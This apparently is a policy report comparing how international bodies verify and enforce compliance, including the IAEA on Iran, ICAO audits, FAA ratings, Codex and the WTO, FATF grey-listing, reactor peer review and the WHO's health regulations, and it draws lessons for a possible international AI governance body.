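An exiled opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. As the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept to the limits at first but complied less as American pressure grew.

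A separate dispute concerned the uranium particles from undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance (UN Geneva, 2025). In its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board cited the agency's conclusion that three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured secret programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The Board also accused Iran of cleaning up locations and giving explanations that were not technically credible. Most of the breach therefore concerned old activities and Iran's failure to account for them. The Board delayed its report to the Security Council to give Iran time to cooperate.

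Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They also prevented an inspection, planned for 13 June, of another enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June. Inspectors have never been inside that plant, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know its exact location or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*).

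Inspectors regained some access after the bombing and then lost most of it again. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025. By November the IAEA had inspected many of the facilities that the strikes had missed and had agreed with Iran on a process for returning to the others (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled that agreement when the IAEA's Board passed another critical resolution (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A second war broke out on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped all its fieldwork in the country that month. In early June it carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power reactor. Later that month the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and the agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but they did not resume at the bombed sites.

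The Board, meanwhile, kept putting off its report. The Statute requires the report but sets no deadline. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Board held back in September 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 in the hope that Iran would change course. It did vote in June, by 21 to three with ten abstentions, to record that Iran had not remedied the breach (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)). The Board sent the case to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the original finding, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

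Russia and China could block new sanctions on Iran, but the earlier UN sanctions had already returned through a mechanism called snapback, which was part of the Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop them. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. Denmark voted against continuing sanctions relief and supported snapback as a consequence of Iran's non-compliance, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*.

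Russia maintains that the 2015 resolution expired in October 2025 and that the Council has no further business with Iran's programme. On 17 September 2026 it joined China in vetoing the renewal of the expert panel that monitors the sanctions, although 11 members voted in favour (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The sanctions stayed in place, but the panel lost its mandate to report on evasion. The Council still met on 27 October to hear Grossi, since a veto cannot prevent a discussion. Observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

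As of late November 2026, inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, and nobody outside Iran could account for the country's highly enriched uranium. Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran's president had offered in September to accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

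### The charge of partiality

Iran says the IAEA sides with its attackers. After the first strikes, Iran accused Grossi of "partiality and passivity" (Alvira) and the agency of double standards. In November 2026 its foreign ministry called the agency's reports one-sided because the agency acknowledged that the attacks had disrupted inspections but did not name them as the main cause (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026). Two weeks later Iran's nuclear chief ruled out visits to sites under threat or attack as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

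Grossi denies the double standard. He told the Board in June 2026 that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo" (IAEA). He was speaking about nuclear safety in general, shortly after a drone strike damaged equipment at a power plant in the United Arab Emirates. On inspections, he says Iran has a legal obligation to give access and cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

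The June 2025 finding concerned unanswered questions from years before, so the attacks cannot explain it. The attacks are a better excuse for Iran's conduct since then. Iran's ambassador says that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible", while the Western powers cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remains. But Iran has also failed to send an updated account of its nuclear material, which it could do without giving anyone access to those sites.

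Iran's demand for a condemnation has a precedent in the Board's 1981 condemnation of Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. But the Board makes such decisions, and Alvira argues that Iran wrongly blames the agency's technical staff for the politics of its members. The distinction is sound, but it may not reassure Iran, whose facilities came under attack the day after the members voted against it. Iran also has to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors, while Israel, which is outside the treaty, does not.

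### Does inspection fail without enforcement?

North Korea built nuclear weapons after inspectors caught it cheating, and Syria kept using chemical weapons after the OPCW exposed its false declaration. These cases suggest that inspection is useless unless someone is ready to punish a breach. Iraq's case also supports this view, because its government hid a weapons programme from routine inspectors but lost it to inspectors backed by sanctions and a military victory. Syria surrendered most of its chemical stockpile under threat of air strikes, and kept the rest once it could count on Russia's veto.

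Force can also destroy the knowledge that inspection depends on. Until June 2025, governments knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and its level of enrichment. The bombing that month set back Iran's ability to make more, but it also led Iran to shut the inspectors out, so nobody can now say where the existing stock is. In Iraq in 2003, two governments went to war despite the inspectors' evidence. Neither case suggests that more enforcement always makes inspection work better.

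Inspectors look more successful when judged by the warning they give and the facts they establish, whatever governments do next. In North Korea, their samples from 1992 gave warning 14 years before the country's first nuclear test, and the negotiations that followed froze its plutonium production for eight of those years. In Iran, satellites and intelligence agencies have not publicly replaced the information lost when inspectors lost access, which shows how much the inspectors had been contributing.

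However, catching a cheat does not always mean that inspection succeeded. Routine inspection gave no warning about Iraq before 1991. It also partly failed in Syria, where the OPCW established who had carried out attacks but Russia rejected its findings, so governments never agreed on the facts. Inspectors usually did not find the first clue either. In Iraq, North Korea and Iran, it came at least partly from defectors, exiles or another country's satellites, and the inspectors turned it into evidence that more governments could trust.

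Inspection seems to have helped most by giving governments time and shared evidence. They used both when the great powers agreed, as over Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2006, and much less when one of those powers protected the accused state. These four cases are the notorious ones, so they leave out any state that inspection deterred from cheating. Estimating that deterrent effect takes statistical evidence.

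### Conclusions for AI

Wasil and colleagues studied the IAEA, the OPCW and three other arrangements, and concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification. Their main evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, a member, ran a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat from 1973 to 1991, with more than 50,000 staff, and the world learned of it from defectors. The contrast with nuclear inspection is less sharp than they suggest, since Iraq hid a large nuclear programme under a treaty that did have inspectors. Together, the two cases support the power to search undeclared sites more than they support inspection in general.

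They also warn against decisions that need everyone's agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate their controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, works by consensus. Russia has held up changes to the control lists, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. An agreement between two countries avoids this problem but depends on their relations. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

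Wasil and colleagues mostly raise questions about enforcement. They ask which penalties an AI body should impose itself, and how far it should rely on the Security Council and on individual governments. They write that the IAEA and the OPCW can only report violations to the Council, which is a little too strong, because they also describe how the OPCW suspended Syria. But their concern about deadlock is especially relevant to AI, because the United States and China, which they call the two leading AI powers, both hold vetoes. An AI body that depended on the Council for its penalties could not penalise either country without that country's consent.

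Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, draws a similar lesson from Iran in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. He favours an inspection body for AI and thinks it would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. He argues that the IAEA largely had the access and reputation it needed in Iran, and that few people doubted its main conclusions, yet "bombs are still falling". He still expects an AI body to be useful where countries want the same thing, such as stopping AI from helping anyone make biological weapons. By checking that everyone met minimum standards, it could assure each country that its rivals were not abandoning all caution. It could not settle what to do about a country that rejected the rules, or about a danger that the rules did not cover.

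Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, a question on which even the United States and Israel seemed to disagree. He expects the same problem with AI. An international body might keep track of the ten largest data centres but struggle with the top thousand, and it might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

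Time may be an even greater difficulty. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, so that governments would have time to negotiate if it began to move towards one. Brundage thinks the equivalent interval for AI could be months, but might be hours or even seconds for some dangerous changes. The IAEA's Board took almost 15 months to pass its finding on Iran to the Security Council. Brundage suggests AI systems might one day do some of the auditing, fast enough to keep up, though he says nobody yet knows for which risks that would work.

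## How do guidance bodies get states to follow standards they may ignore?

Members of most guidance bodies never promised to follow the standards, so these bodies cannot report a state for breaking a promise, as the IAEA and the OPCW can. Airlines, food exporters and banks in most of the world still follow international rules that their governments could legally set aside. This is usually because somebody outside the guidance body, such as a foreign regulator, a trading partner or a bank, has made the standard a condition of something the state wants.

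### Aviation: comply or give notice

ICAO is a mixed case, closer to an inspection body than the others in this section. Its standards are based on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, and since 1999 it has audited the aviation authorities of nearly all its members under a standing programme. But states may opt out of a standard, and ICAO cannot impose penalties.

Article 38 of the convention, in the text published by the United Nations (1948), lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers different rules necessary, but the state must notify ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules has 60 days to give notice or explain what it will do. ICAO's Council then informs every other member.

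The notice has consequences because Article 33 requires members to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and licences for crew only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A state with laxer rules loses the guarantee that other countries will accept its planes and pilots. Under Article 40, an aircraft or pilot whose certificate records a shortfall may fly internationally only with the permission of each state it enters. So a government can opt out fairly freely for domestic flights, but other states may then refuse entry to its airlines' planes and pilots.

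Many governments are bad at reporting how their rules and practices differ from ICAO's standards. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that only a little over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying and reporting these differences. About 80% had trouble publishing the significant ones in the official handbook that foreign pilots and airlines consult. A government that reports no differences may therefore not comply fully, because it may never have checked.

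The audits partly make up for this. ICAO's auditors work through a list of standard questions, 790 of them in the edition they used for 2022 to 2024, about a country's laws, staff and procedures. They mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory, and the score, called effective implementation, is a simple percentage:

Effective implementation = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

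A country that satisfies the auditors on 483 of the 700 questions that apply to it scores 69%, which is also the worldwide average that ICAO reported in July 2026. Every question counts equally, so a missing procedure for updating regulations can lower the score as much as a missing team of inspectors. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to flight safety.

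ICAO breaks the average down into eight elements of a safety system. These are its figures for 159 states:

| What the auditors examine | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| The aviation authority and its functions | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
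| Surveillance of the industry | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Governments are better at passing aviation laws than at making airlines fix the problems inspectors find, and their enforcement has hardly improved in ten years. The gap is widest in West and Central Africa, where the average score in 2024 was 83% for aviation law and 36% for resolving safety problems. Worldwide, about 40% of states have no working procedure for increasing penalties on an airline that does not fix a known fault.

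Between 2014 and 2024, 50 states raised their scores from one audit to the next, by an average of 21 points, while 39 states (44%) lost an average of 15. ICAO takes the net gain of about five points as a sign that the programme works. It also credits the audits, along with better technology and other measures, for the fall in fatal accidents since 1999. Its evidence is a projection of how many crashes there would have been if traffic had grown but the accident rate had stayed at the lowest level it reached between 1975 and 1999. This projection cannot separate the effect of the audits from that of better aircraft.

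The programme also depends on states' cooperation. Six members, among them Somalia and Yemen, had never had an audit by the end of 2024, and states postponed ten audits and other checks over the previous three years. In 2025 ICAO carried out 20 checks, with seven postponements, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). It recorded 2,862 findings that year and closed 985.

If auditors find a danger serious enough to threaten international flights, ICAO declares a significant safety concern. It publishes unresolved concerns, and its *Safety Audit Results* website lets anyone look up a country's scores. ICAO can do no more than publicize problems. UNRIC's *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* explains that it cannot close a country's airspace or impose sanctions. In May 2021 Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk and arrested an opposition journalist on board. ICAO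 expressed strong concern and called an urgent Council meeting, while the European Union announced economic sanctions and a ban on Belarusian airlines.

### How the United States uses ICAO's standards

The United States has made ICAO's standards a condition of access to its market. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has rated countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. According to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team, including inspectors and a lawyer, usually spends a week with the country's aviation authority. The team uses a checklist of ICAO's standards on crew licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness, divided into the same eight groups as ICAO's audits. A country gets Category 1 if it meets the standards in every group and Category 2 if it fails in any of them.

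Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any or start code-sharing, in which one airline sells seats on another's flight as if they were its own. The FAA does not assess individual airlines, so a well-run carrier suffers for its government's weaknesses. This is unfair but probably useful, because it gives the airline a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

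Mexico lost its Category 1 safety rating from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in May 2021 and regained it 28 months later. In the meantime, its airlines' share of the US-Mexico market fell from 32% to about 27%, according to Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). Foreign carriers could still add flights throughout. Skift (2023) reported that the head of Mexico's air transport chamber put the cost to national airlines at more than $1 billion, though she was speaking for the industry. The FAA also sent experts several times over two years to help Mexico fix the problems, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

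The FAA makes its own judgements, which can differ from ICAO's. ICAO raised two significant safety concerns about India in December 2012 and confirmed in August 2013 that India had resolved them. The FAA still downgraded India five months later and restored its rating in 2015, according to The New Indian Express' *US FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight standards from November 16-20* (2026). Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017, but the FAA kept it in Category 2 until April 2025, as Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) reported. Thai Airways had flown to New York and Los Angeles before Thailand's downgrade in 2015.

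Only countries that want access to the American market feel this pressure. The FAA drops a country from its list when the country's airlines no longer serve the United States and the country's regulator has been out of contact for a long time. The European Union extends the pressure by keeping its own list of banned airlines, but both lists threaten a country less if its airlines fly mostly domestic routes.

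### Food: a voluntary standard with a trade court behind it

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets food standards but has no auditors. The UN's food and health agencies set it up in 1963, and more than 180 countries now belong. Committees of national officials, advised by independent scientists, draft the standards, such as the highest safe level of a drug residue in meat. For thirty years, governments could ignore these standards with little consequence.

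That changed in January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) came into being and its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures took effect. The agreement limits the use of food safety rules as a disguised barrier to imports, and it names Codex as the benchmark for food. If a country's rule conforms to the Codex standard, the WTO presumes that the rule is lawful. A country may set a stricter rule if it can justify it with a scientific risk assessment. If evidence is insufficient, it may act provisionally while it looks for more.

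Codex standards remained voluntary, but a government that sets stricter rules can now have to defend them in a trade dispute. A country does not break trade law by having weaker rules than Codex, although it may struggle to sell its food abroad.

The best-known test concerned beef from cattle given growth hormones, which ranchers in the United States and Canada use to make the animals put on weight faster. The European Community banned the practice in the 1980s, after a public scare about residues in veal, and from 1989 it refused imports of treated meat. In July 1995 Codex voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards for five of the six hormones in question. It set residue limits for two synthetic hormones and decided that three natural ones needed no limit when farmers used them properly.

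The United States and Canada brought complaints to the WTO the following year. The first panel ruled in 1997 that Europe's rules had to conform to the Codex standards unless Europe could justify the difference. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected part of that reasoning. It said that sovereign states had not agreed to make Codex standards compulsory, and that Europe was free to aim for a higher level of protection than Codex. But Europe lost because its scientific studies dealt with the general dangers of hormones and did not assess the risk from residues in treated meat.

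Europe kept the ban. In 1999 WTO arbitrators therefore allowed the United States to impose tariffs on European goods up to the value of its lost trade, which they put at $116.8 million a year, and allowed Canada a further C$11.3 million. The Americans put 100% duties on products such as Roquefort cheese and truffles. The dispute ran for another decade and included a second round of litigation over new European studies. It ended in 2009 with a bargain in which Europe kept the ban but opened a quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the United States began to withdraw its tariffs.

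Codex therefore supplied the benchmark and the WTO supplied the judgment and the penalty, but a rich importer could still choose to keep its policy and accept the tariffs. A poorer country that depended on a few exports would have found the same tariffs much harder to bear. Another government must also bring a case, so the system gives little protection against a bad rule that hurts no exporter.

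Once a Codex standard could decide a trade dispute, governments fought harder over its text. In 2012 the commission adopted limits for ractopamine, another drug that makes livestock grow leaner, by 69 votes to 67, over the opposition of the European Union and China. Members of a purely advisory body can more easily let scientists settle such questions. Enforcement has also weakened because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. It has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can stall by appealing.

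### Money laundering: the grey list

The Group of Seven large economies set up FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing as well. Its 40 recommendations to governments include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, through FATF itself or one of nine regional bodies modelled on it.

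FATF checks states' compliance through mutual evaluation, a form of peer review. Officials from other countries read a state's laws, then visit for about two weeks to question regulators, police and banks. They grade the laws against each of the 40 recommendations. They also grade 11 practical outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers, so a country cannot pass just by copying a model law.

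Poor grades lead to a closer review. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a state could trigger one by getting either of the two lowest of four grades on at least 20 recommendations, or the lowest grade on at least six outcomes. The state then normally had a year to improve. If it did not, FATF's members could place it on the grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". A listed government agrees to an action plan with deadlines, and the members review its progress at meetings held three times a year. They visit the country once more before removing it from the list.

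South Africa went through the whole process. FATF published its evaluation of the country in October 2021, listed it in February 2023 with 22 actions to complete, and removed it from the list in October 2025. FATF also keeps a blacklist for the worst cases, which in 2025 contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. It asks its members to take countermeasures against North Korea and Iran, such as restricting their banks.

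For countries on the grey list, FATF asks governments and banks only to take the listing into account when they assess risk. A bank may respond by asking more questions about each payment, or decide that the business is no longer worth the trouble. European Union law goes further. The EU usually adds the countries FATF lists to its own list of high-risk countries, and European banks must then apply stricter checks.

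In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that this market reaction is the source of FATF's power. In her account, banks and investors use a public list from a credible assessor to identify risky countries. Some then restrict the capital they supply, and governments that compete for capital change their policies to get off the list. To test this, she examined when states criminalized terrorist financing in the way FATF recommends, and found that listed states were more likely to do so.

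A study of this kind must account for the fact that FATF does not choose countries at random. A listed government also faces diplomatic pressure and receives technical help, so it might change its laws even if no investor noticed the list. A new criminal law is also an early step, since the aviation scores suggest that governments find it easier to pass laws than to enforce them.

### Does the market really punish listed countries?

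The largest estimate comes from a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* by Kida and Paetzold. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and used a machine-learning technique to select which of a large set of economic and political variables to control for. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the grey list. By type of capital, the estimated falls were 3.0% of GDP for direct investment, 2.9% for shares and bonds, and 3.6% for other flows, mainly bank loans and deposits. These add up to 9.5% rather than 7.6% because they were estimated separately.

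These effects are very large for a list that carries no formal sanction, but there are reasons for caution. FATF tends to list countries with weak institutions, which may be losing investors for other reasons, and the technique can adjust only for measured factors. Few countries were on the list at any one time, and an average across such different economies is a poor guide to the effect on any one of them.

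Other evidence points to a smaller effect. In a 2016 study for the Center for Global Development, Collin, Cook and Soramäki used records from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments. They found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. The fall was larger in payments from countries whose own controls were weak, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most careful banks are the ones penalizing listed countries. They found only limited signs of an effect on trade.

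Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) go further in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a conference paper they describe as work in progress. Their results cast doubt on whether market pressure explains FATF's influence at all. The United Arab Emirates also fits the market theory poorly. FATF listed it in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024. The country attracted record foreign direct investment in both 2022 and 2023, yet its government still hurried to complete the action plan.

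Both sides accept that FATF has influence, and they disagree mainly about how the list works. Governments may fear a loss of investment that seldom comes, or resent appearing beside countries they consider disreputable. Officials who spend years in evaluations may also come to share FATF's view of the problem. If fear of losing investment is enough to make governments comply, the threat could keep working despite evidence that it is exaggerated, but probably not indefinitely. A government that saw its neighbours go on and off the list unharmed would have less reason to comply quickly.

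Listing is also a political decision. FATF's members decide by consensus, and countries with powerful allies can be hard to list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but through 2025 its members did not agree to Ukraine's repeated requests to put Russia on the blacklist.

### Reactor safety: review by invitation

The IAEA's reactor safety standards bind the agency's own operations and the projects it assists, but national governments may choose whether to follow them. The agency encourages governments to do so mainly through the Integrated Regulatory Review Service. A state asks for a review and first assesses itself. A team of senior regulators from other countries then compares its laws and its regulator with the standards. The team makes recommendations and notes good practice that others could copy. Some years later, a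 follow-up team usually returns, again by invitation, to see what has changed.

The agency has put itself through the same process, and the reviewers it invited were frank about what needed to improve. Ten regulators from ten countries, with two IAEA staff and an Austrian observer, spent ten days examining how the agency controls radiation in its own laboratories, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*. They called the system well established, but told the agency's in-house regulator to develop an inspection programme and adopt a formal process for writing its regulations. They also asked the agency to check that the regulator had enough staff and money.

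After a Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, Sweden detected the fallout before Moscow admitted the accident. Within months, governments agreed on conventions about early warning and emergency help. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. It contains general principles rather than detailed technical rules, and every three years each member writes a report on how it meets those principles. Other members send written questions, and their officials discuss the report in small groups. The treaty provides for no inspections or penalties. Its supporters call it an incentive convention, meaning that states take part because they all benefit from safer reactors and because a serious accident anywhere damages the industry everywhere.

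Japan's experience before the Fukushima accident of 2011 shows how much such reviews can miss. The convention requires members to separate the nuclear regulator effectively from bodies that promote nuclear power, but Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted it. Other members had reviewed Japan's reports at four regular meetings by 2008, and an IAEA team had visited in 2007. That team judged the regulator to be independent in practice, though it advised Japan to make this clearer in law and to resolve the regulator's overlap with a second safety body. The regulator was still part of the ministry when the tsunami struck. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators, and Japan then created a new, separate authority.

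Japan had accepted every form of peer review available and had little reason to fear the result. Reviewers who depend on each other's goodwill may be reluctant to condemn a respected member, and no airline or investor was waiting to act on their findings.

Members also declined to make the convention stricter after Fukushima. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required members to upgrade existing reactors towards the standards for new ones. The United States and Russia were among those that opposed it, and in February 2015 the members settled for a declaration of principles with no legal force.

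The European Union obtained much more from countries that wanted to join. As a condition of membership, Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agreed to close eight Soviet-designed reactors that Western governments considered too dangerous to upgrade at reasonable cost. All eight had shut by the end of 2009, some despite strong local opposition, and the Union paid part of the cost. Technical advice had helped make the reactors safer, but the closures happened because the Union could withhold membership. The Union has since required its members to invite an international peer review of their nuclear regulators at least once every ten years.

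### Health: a duty to report with no lever behind it

The International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO) are binding on 196 states, which gives them more legal force than anything from Codex or FATF. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China had been slow to report the respiratory disease SARS. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, it can ask the government to verify the report, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO may offer to send experts, but it has no right to send them without an invitation.

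The search for the origin of COVID-19 showed the effect that gap can have. The WHO picked up reports of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China for information the next day. China replied on 3 January 2020 that it had 44 cases. Finding the origin of the virus required much more, including blood samples, patient records and access to markets and laboratories. An international team reached Wuhan only in January 2021, after months of negotiation over its terms. It worked there for four weeks beside Chinese scientists who had already done much of the research.

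The team asked for the raw data on 174 early cases but received summaries. In its March 2021 report, the team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the same day that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory theory needed further investigation. In July China rejected his plan for a second phase, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

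A new WHO advisory group examined the question and reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a spread from animals, but that the group could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had still not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, or the details the WHO had requested about animals in the markets and the laboratories' work and safety conditions. More than five years after the outbreak, the WHO could only repeat its request.

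Market pressure discourages states from following the health regulations, because other countries tend to withhold travel and trade from a state that reports an outbreak. In November 2021 South African scientists detected the Omicron variant of the virus, and their government promptly reported it. Within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. Under the regulations, governments should justify such restrictions to the WHO, but they face no penalty if their reasons are poor. A health ministry that watched this would have learned that early reporting is expensive. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a committee to help states carry out the regulations, but gave the WHO no right to inspect.

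### What others can withhold

Standards in aviation, food and, more doubtfully, finance spread because whoever controls access to something businesses want takes the guidance body's work into account. Airlines want landing rights, exporters want customers, and banks want to move money through New York and London. European Union membership gave Eastern European states a similar reason to follow reactor standards. The Chicago Convention did not explicitly set this up as a system of enforcement, and the founders of Codex had no trade court to rely on. In both cases, other institutions added most of the pressure later.

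Leaving enforcement to national regulators and banks avoids the deadlock that protected Syria and North Korea in the Security Council. The FAA can downgrade a country, and a bank can close an account, without anyone else's vote. *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024) groups the IAEA, ICAO, FATF and the WTO's dispute system as possible models for holding states accountable over AI. Of the four, only the WTO can authorise one member to impose trade penalties on another. ICAO and FATF mostly supply information that others act on.

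The guidance body also loses control of the penalty. ICAO had been satisfied with Thailand for eight years before the FAA was, and could not have made the FAA decide sooner. Whoever controls access to the market decides how strictly to interpret the standard, and may have commercial reasons to favor one interpretation.

The pressure is weakest on the most isolated economies and the richest ones. North Korea has so few links to the world's banks that being on FATF's blacklist does it little further harm. The European Union was rich enough to pay for its hormone ban for a decade. The pressure is stronger on the many countries in between, which need access to foreign banks and markets.

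Countries can put pressure on even a dominant country if enough of them act together. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European Union closed its airspace to it the next day, while the FAA still maintained that it was safe to fly. The FAA reversed its position and grounded the aircraft on 13 March. Proposals to certify countries for AI on ICAO's model would need a good comparable to access to airspace, one that most countries want and that several are able and willing to withhold.

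## How much control does a state give up to each kind of body?

Formally, a state gives up far more control to an inspection body than to a guidance body. The difference is smaller in practice, because inspection treaties give the inspected state many ways to protect itself, and because a state can lose a lot by ignoring some voluntary standards.

### From joining to leaving

| Point of control | Nuclear safeguards (states without nuclear weapons) | Chemical Weapons Convention | ICAO | FATF |
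|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | Voluntary, but members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards | Voluntary, but members restrict trade in some chemicals with outsiders | Voluntary, and almost every state belongs | Fewer than 40 countries are members, but regional bodies cover most others |
| Scope | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Chemical weapons, and civilian plants above set thresholds | International flight | Laws and practice on money laundering and terrorist financing |
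| Entry | The IAEA picks the sites | The OPCW picks the plants, and another member can demand a challenge inspection | Auditors visit the aviation authority by arrangement | Assessors visit officials and banks by arrangement |
| Secrets | Confidentiality rules and managed access | Confidentiality rules and managed access | Few at stake | Few at stake |
| Judging a breach | A Board of 35 states, by majority | A Council of 41 states, normally by two-thirds | No verdict, but ICAO publishes scores | The members, by consensus |
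| Opting out of a rule | No | No, for the main articles | Yes, with notice | No legal duty to opt out of |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | 90 days' notice | One year's notice | Possible, but members can still list the country |

Even under nuclear safeguards, a state keeps some control. For example, it can take nuclear material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine once it has agreed terms with the IAEA. No state had done this before Brazil and Australia, which both plan to have nuclear submarines, began negotiating terms.

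States also have unequal influence over the verdict. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA reserves 13 of its 35 Board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms. A country with a large nuclear industry nearly always has a vote on other states' breaches, while a small country may be judged by a Board on which it has no seat. The United States and Russia kept more control under New START, where their own inspectors visited each other's bases and a joint commission decided everything by consensus. The consensus rule also meant that the commission could do nothing when Russia stopped the inspections.

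The right to leave is a state's last protection, but it is harder to use politically than legally. A government that gives notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty more or less announces that it may want nuclear weapons.

### Rules for countries that did not write them

A country with no seat in a guidance body may still have to follow its standards. FATF's members write its recommendations, but most of the countries committed to them are not members. The 23 countries and territories that FATF publicly named as uncooperative in 2000 and 2001 were all non-members. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for how much capital banks should hold, has members from only 28 jurisdictions. Its standards have no legal force, but more than 100 countries apply some version of them, partly because foreign lenders and investors expect it.

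These countries never consented to the rules, and consent is the usual justification for holding a state to a treaty. India, by contrast, refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has never had to accept comprehensive safeguards. In response, the main suppliers of nuclear technology restricted their sales to India for decades, until they made an exception in 2008. Even so, a small economy that depends on foreign banks may well have less practical freedom to reject FATF's recommendations than India had to reject inspectors.

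### Why states choose hard or soft law

Kenneth Abbott, a legal scholar, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, published the best-known explanation of these choices in 2000. They call an arrangement hard law if it is legally binding and precise and gives an outside body authority to interpret and apply it. An arrangement becomes softer as any of these features weakens. The Chemical Weapons Convention is hard in all three respects. New START was binding and extremely precise but gave no authority to a third party. Codex standards are precise but voluntary.

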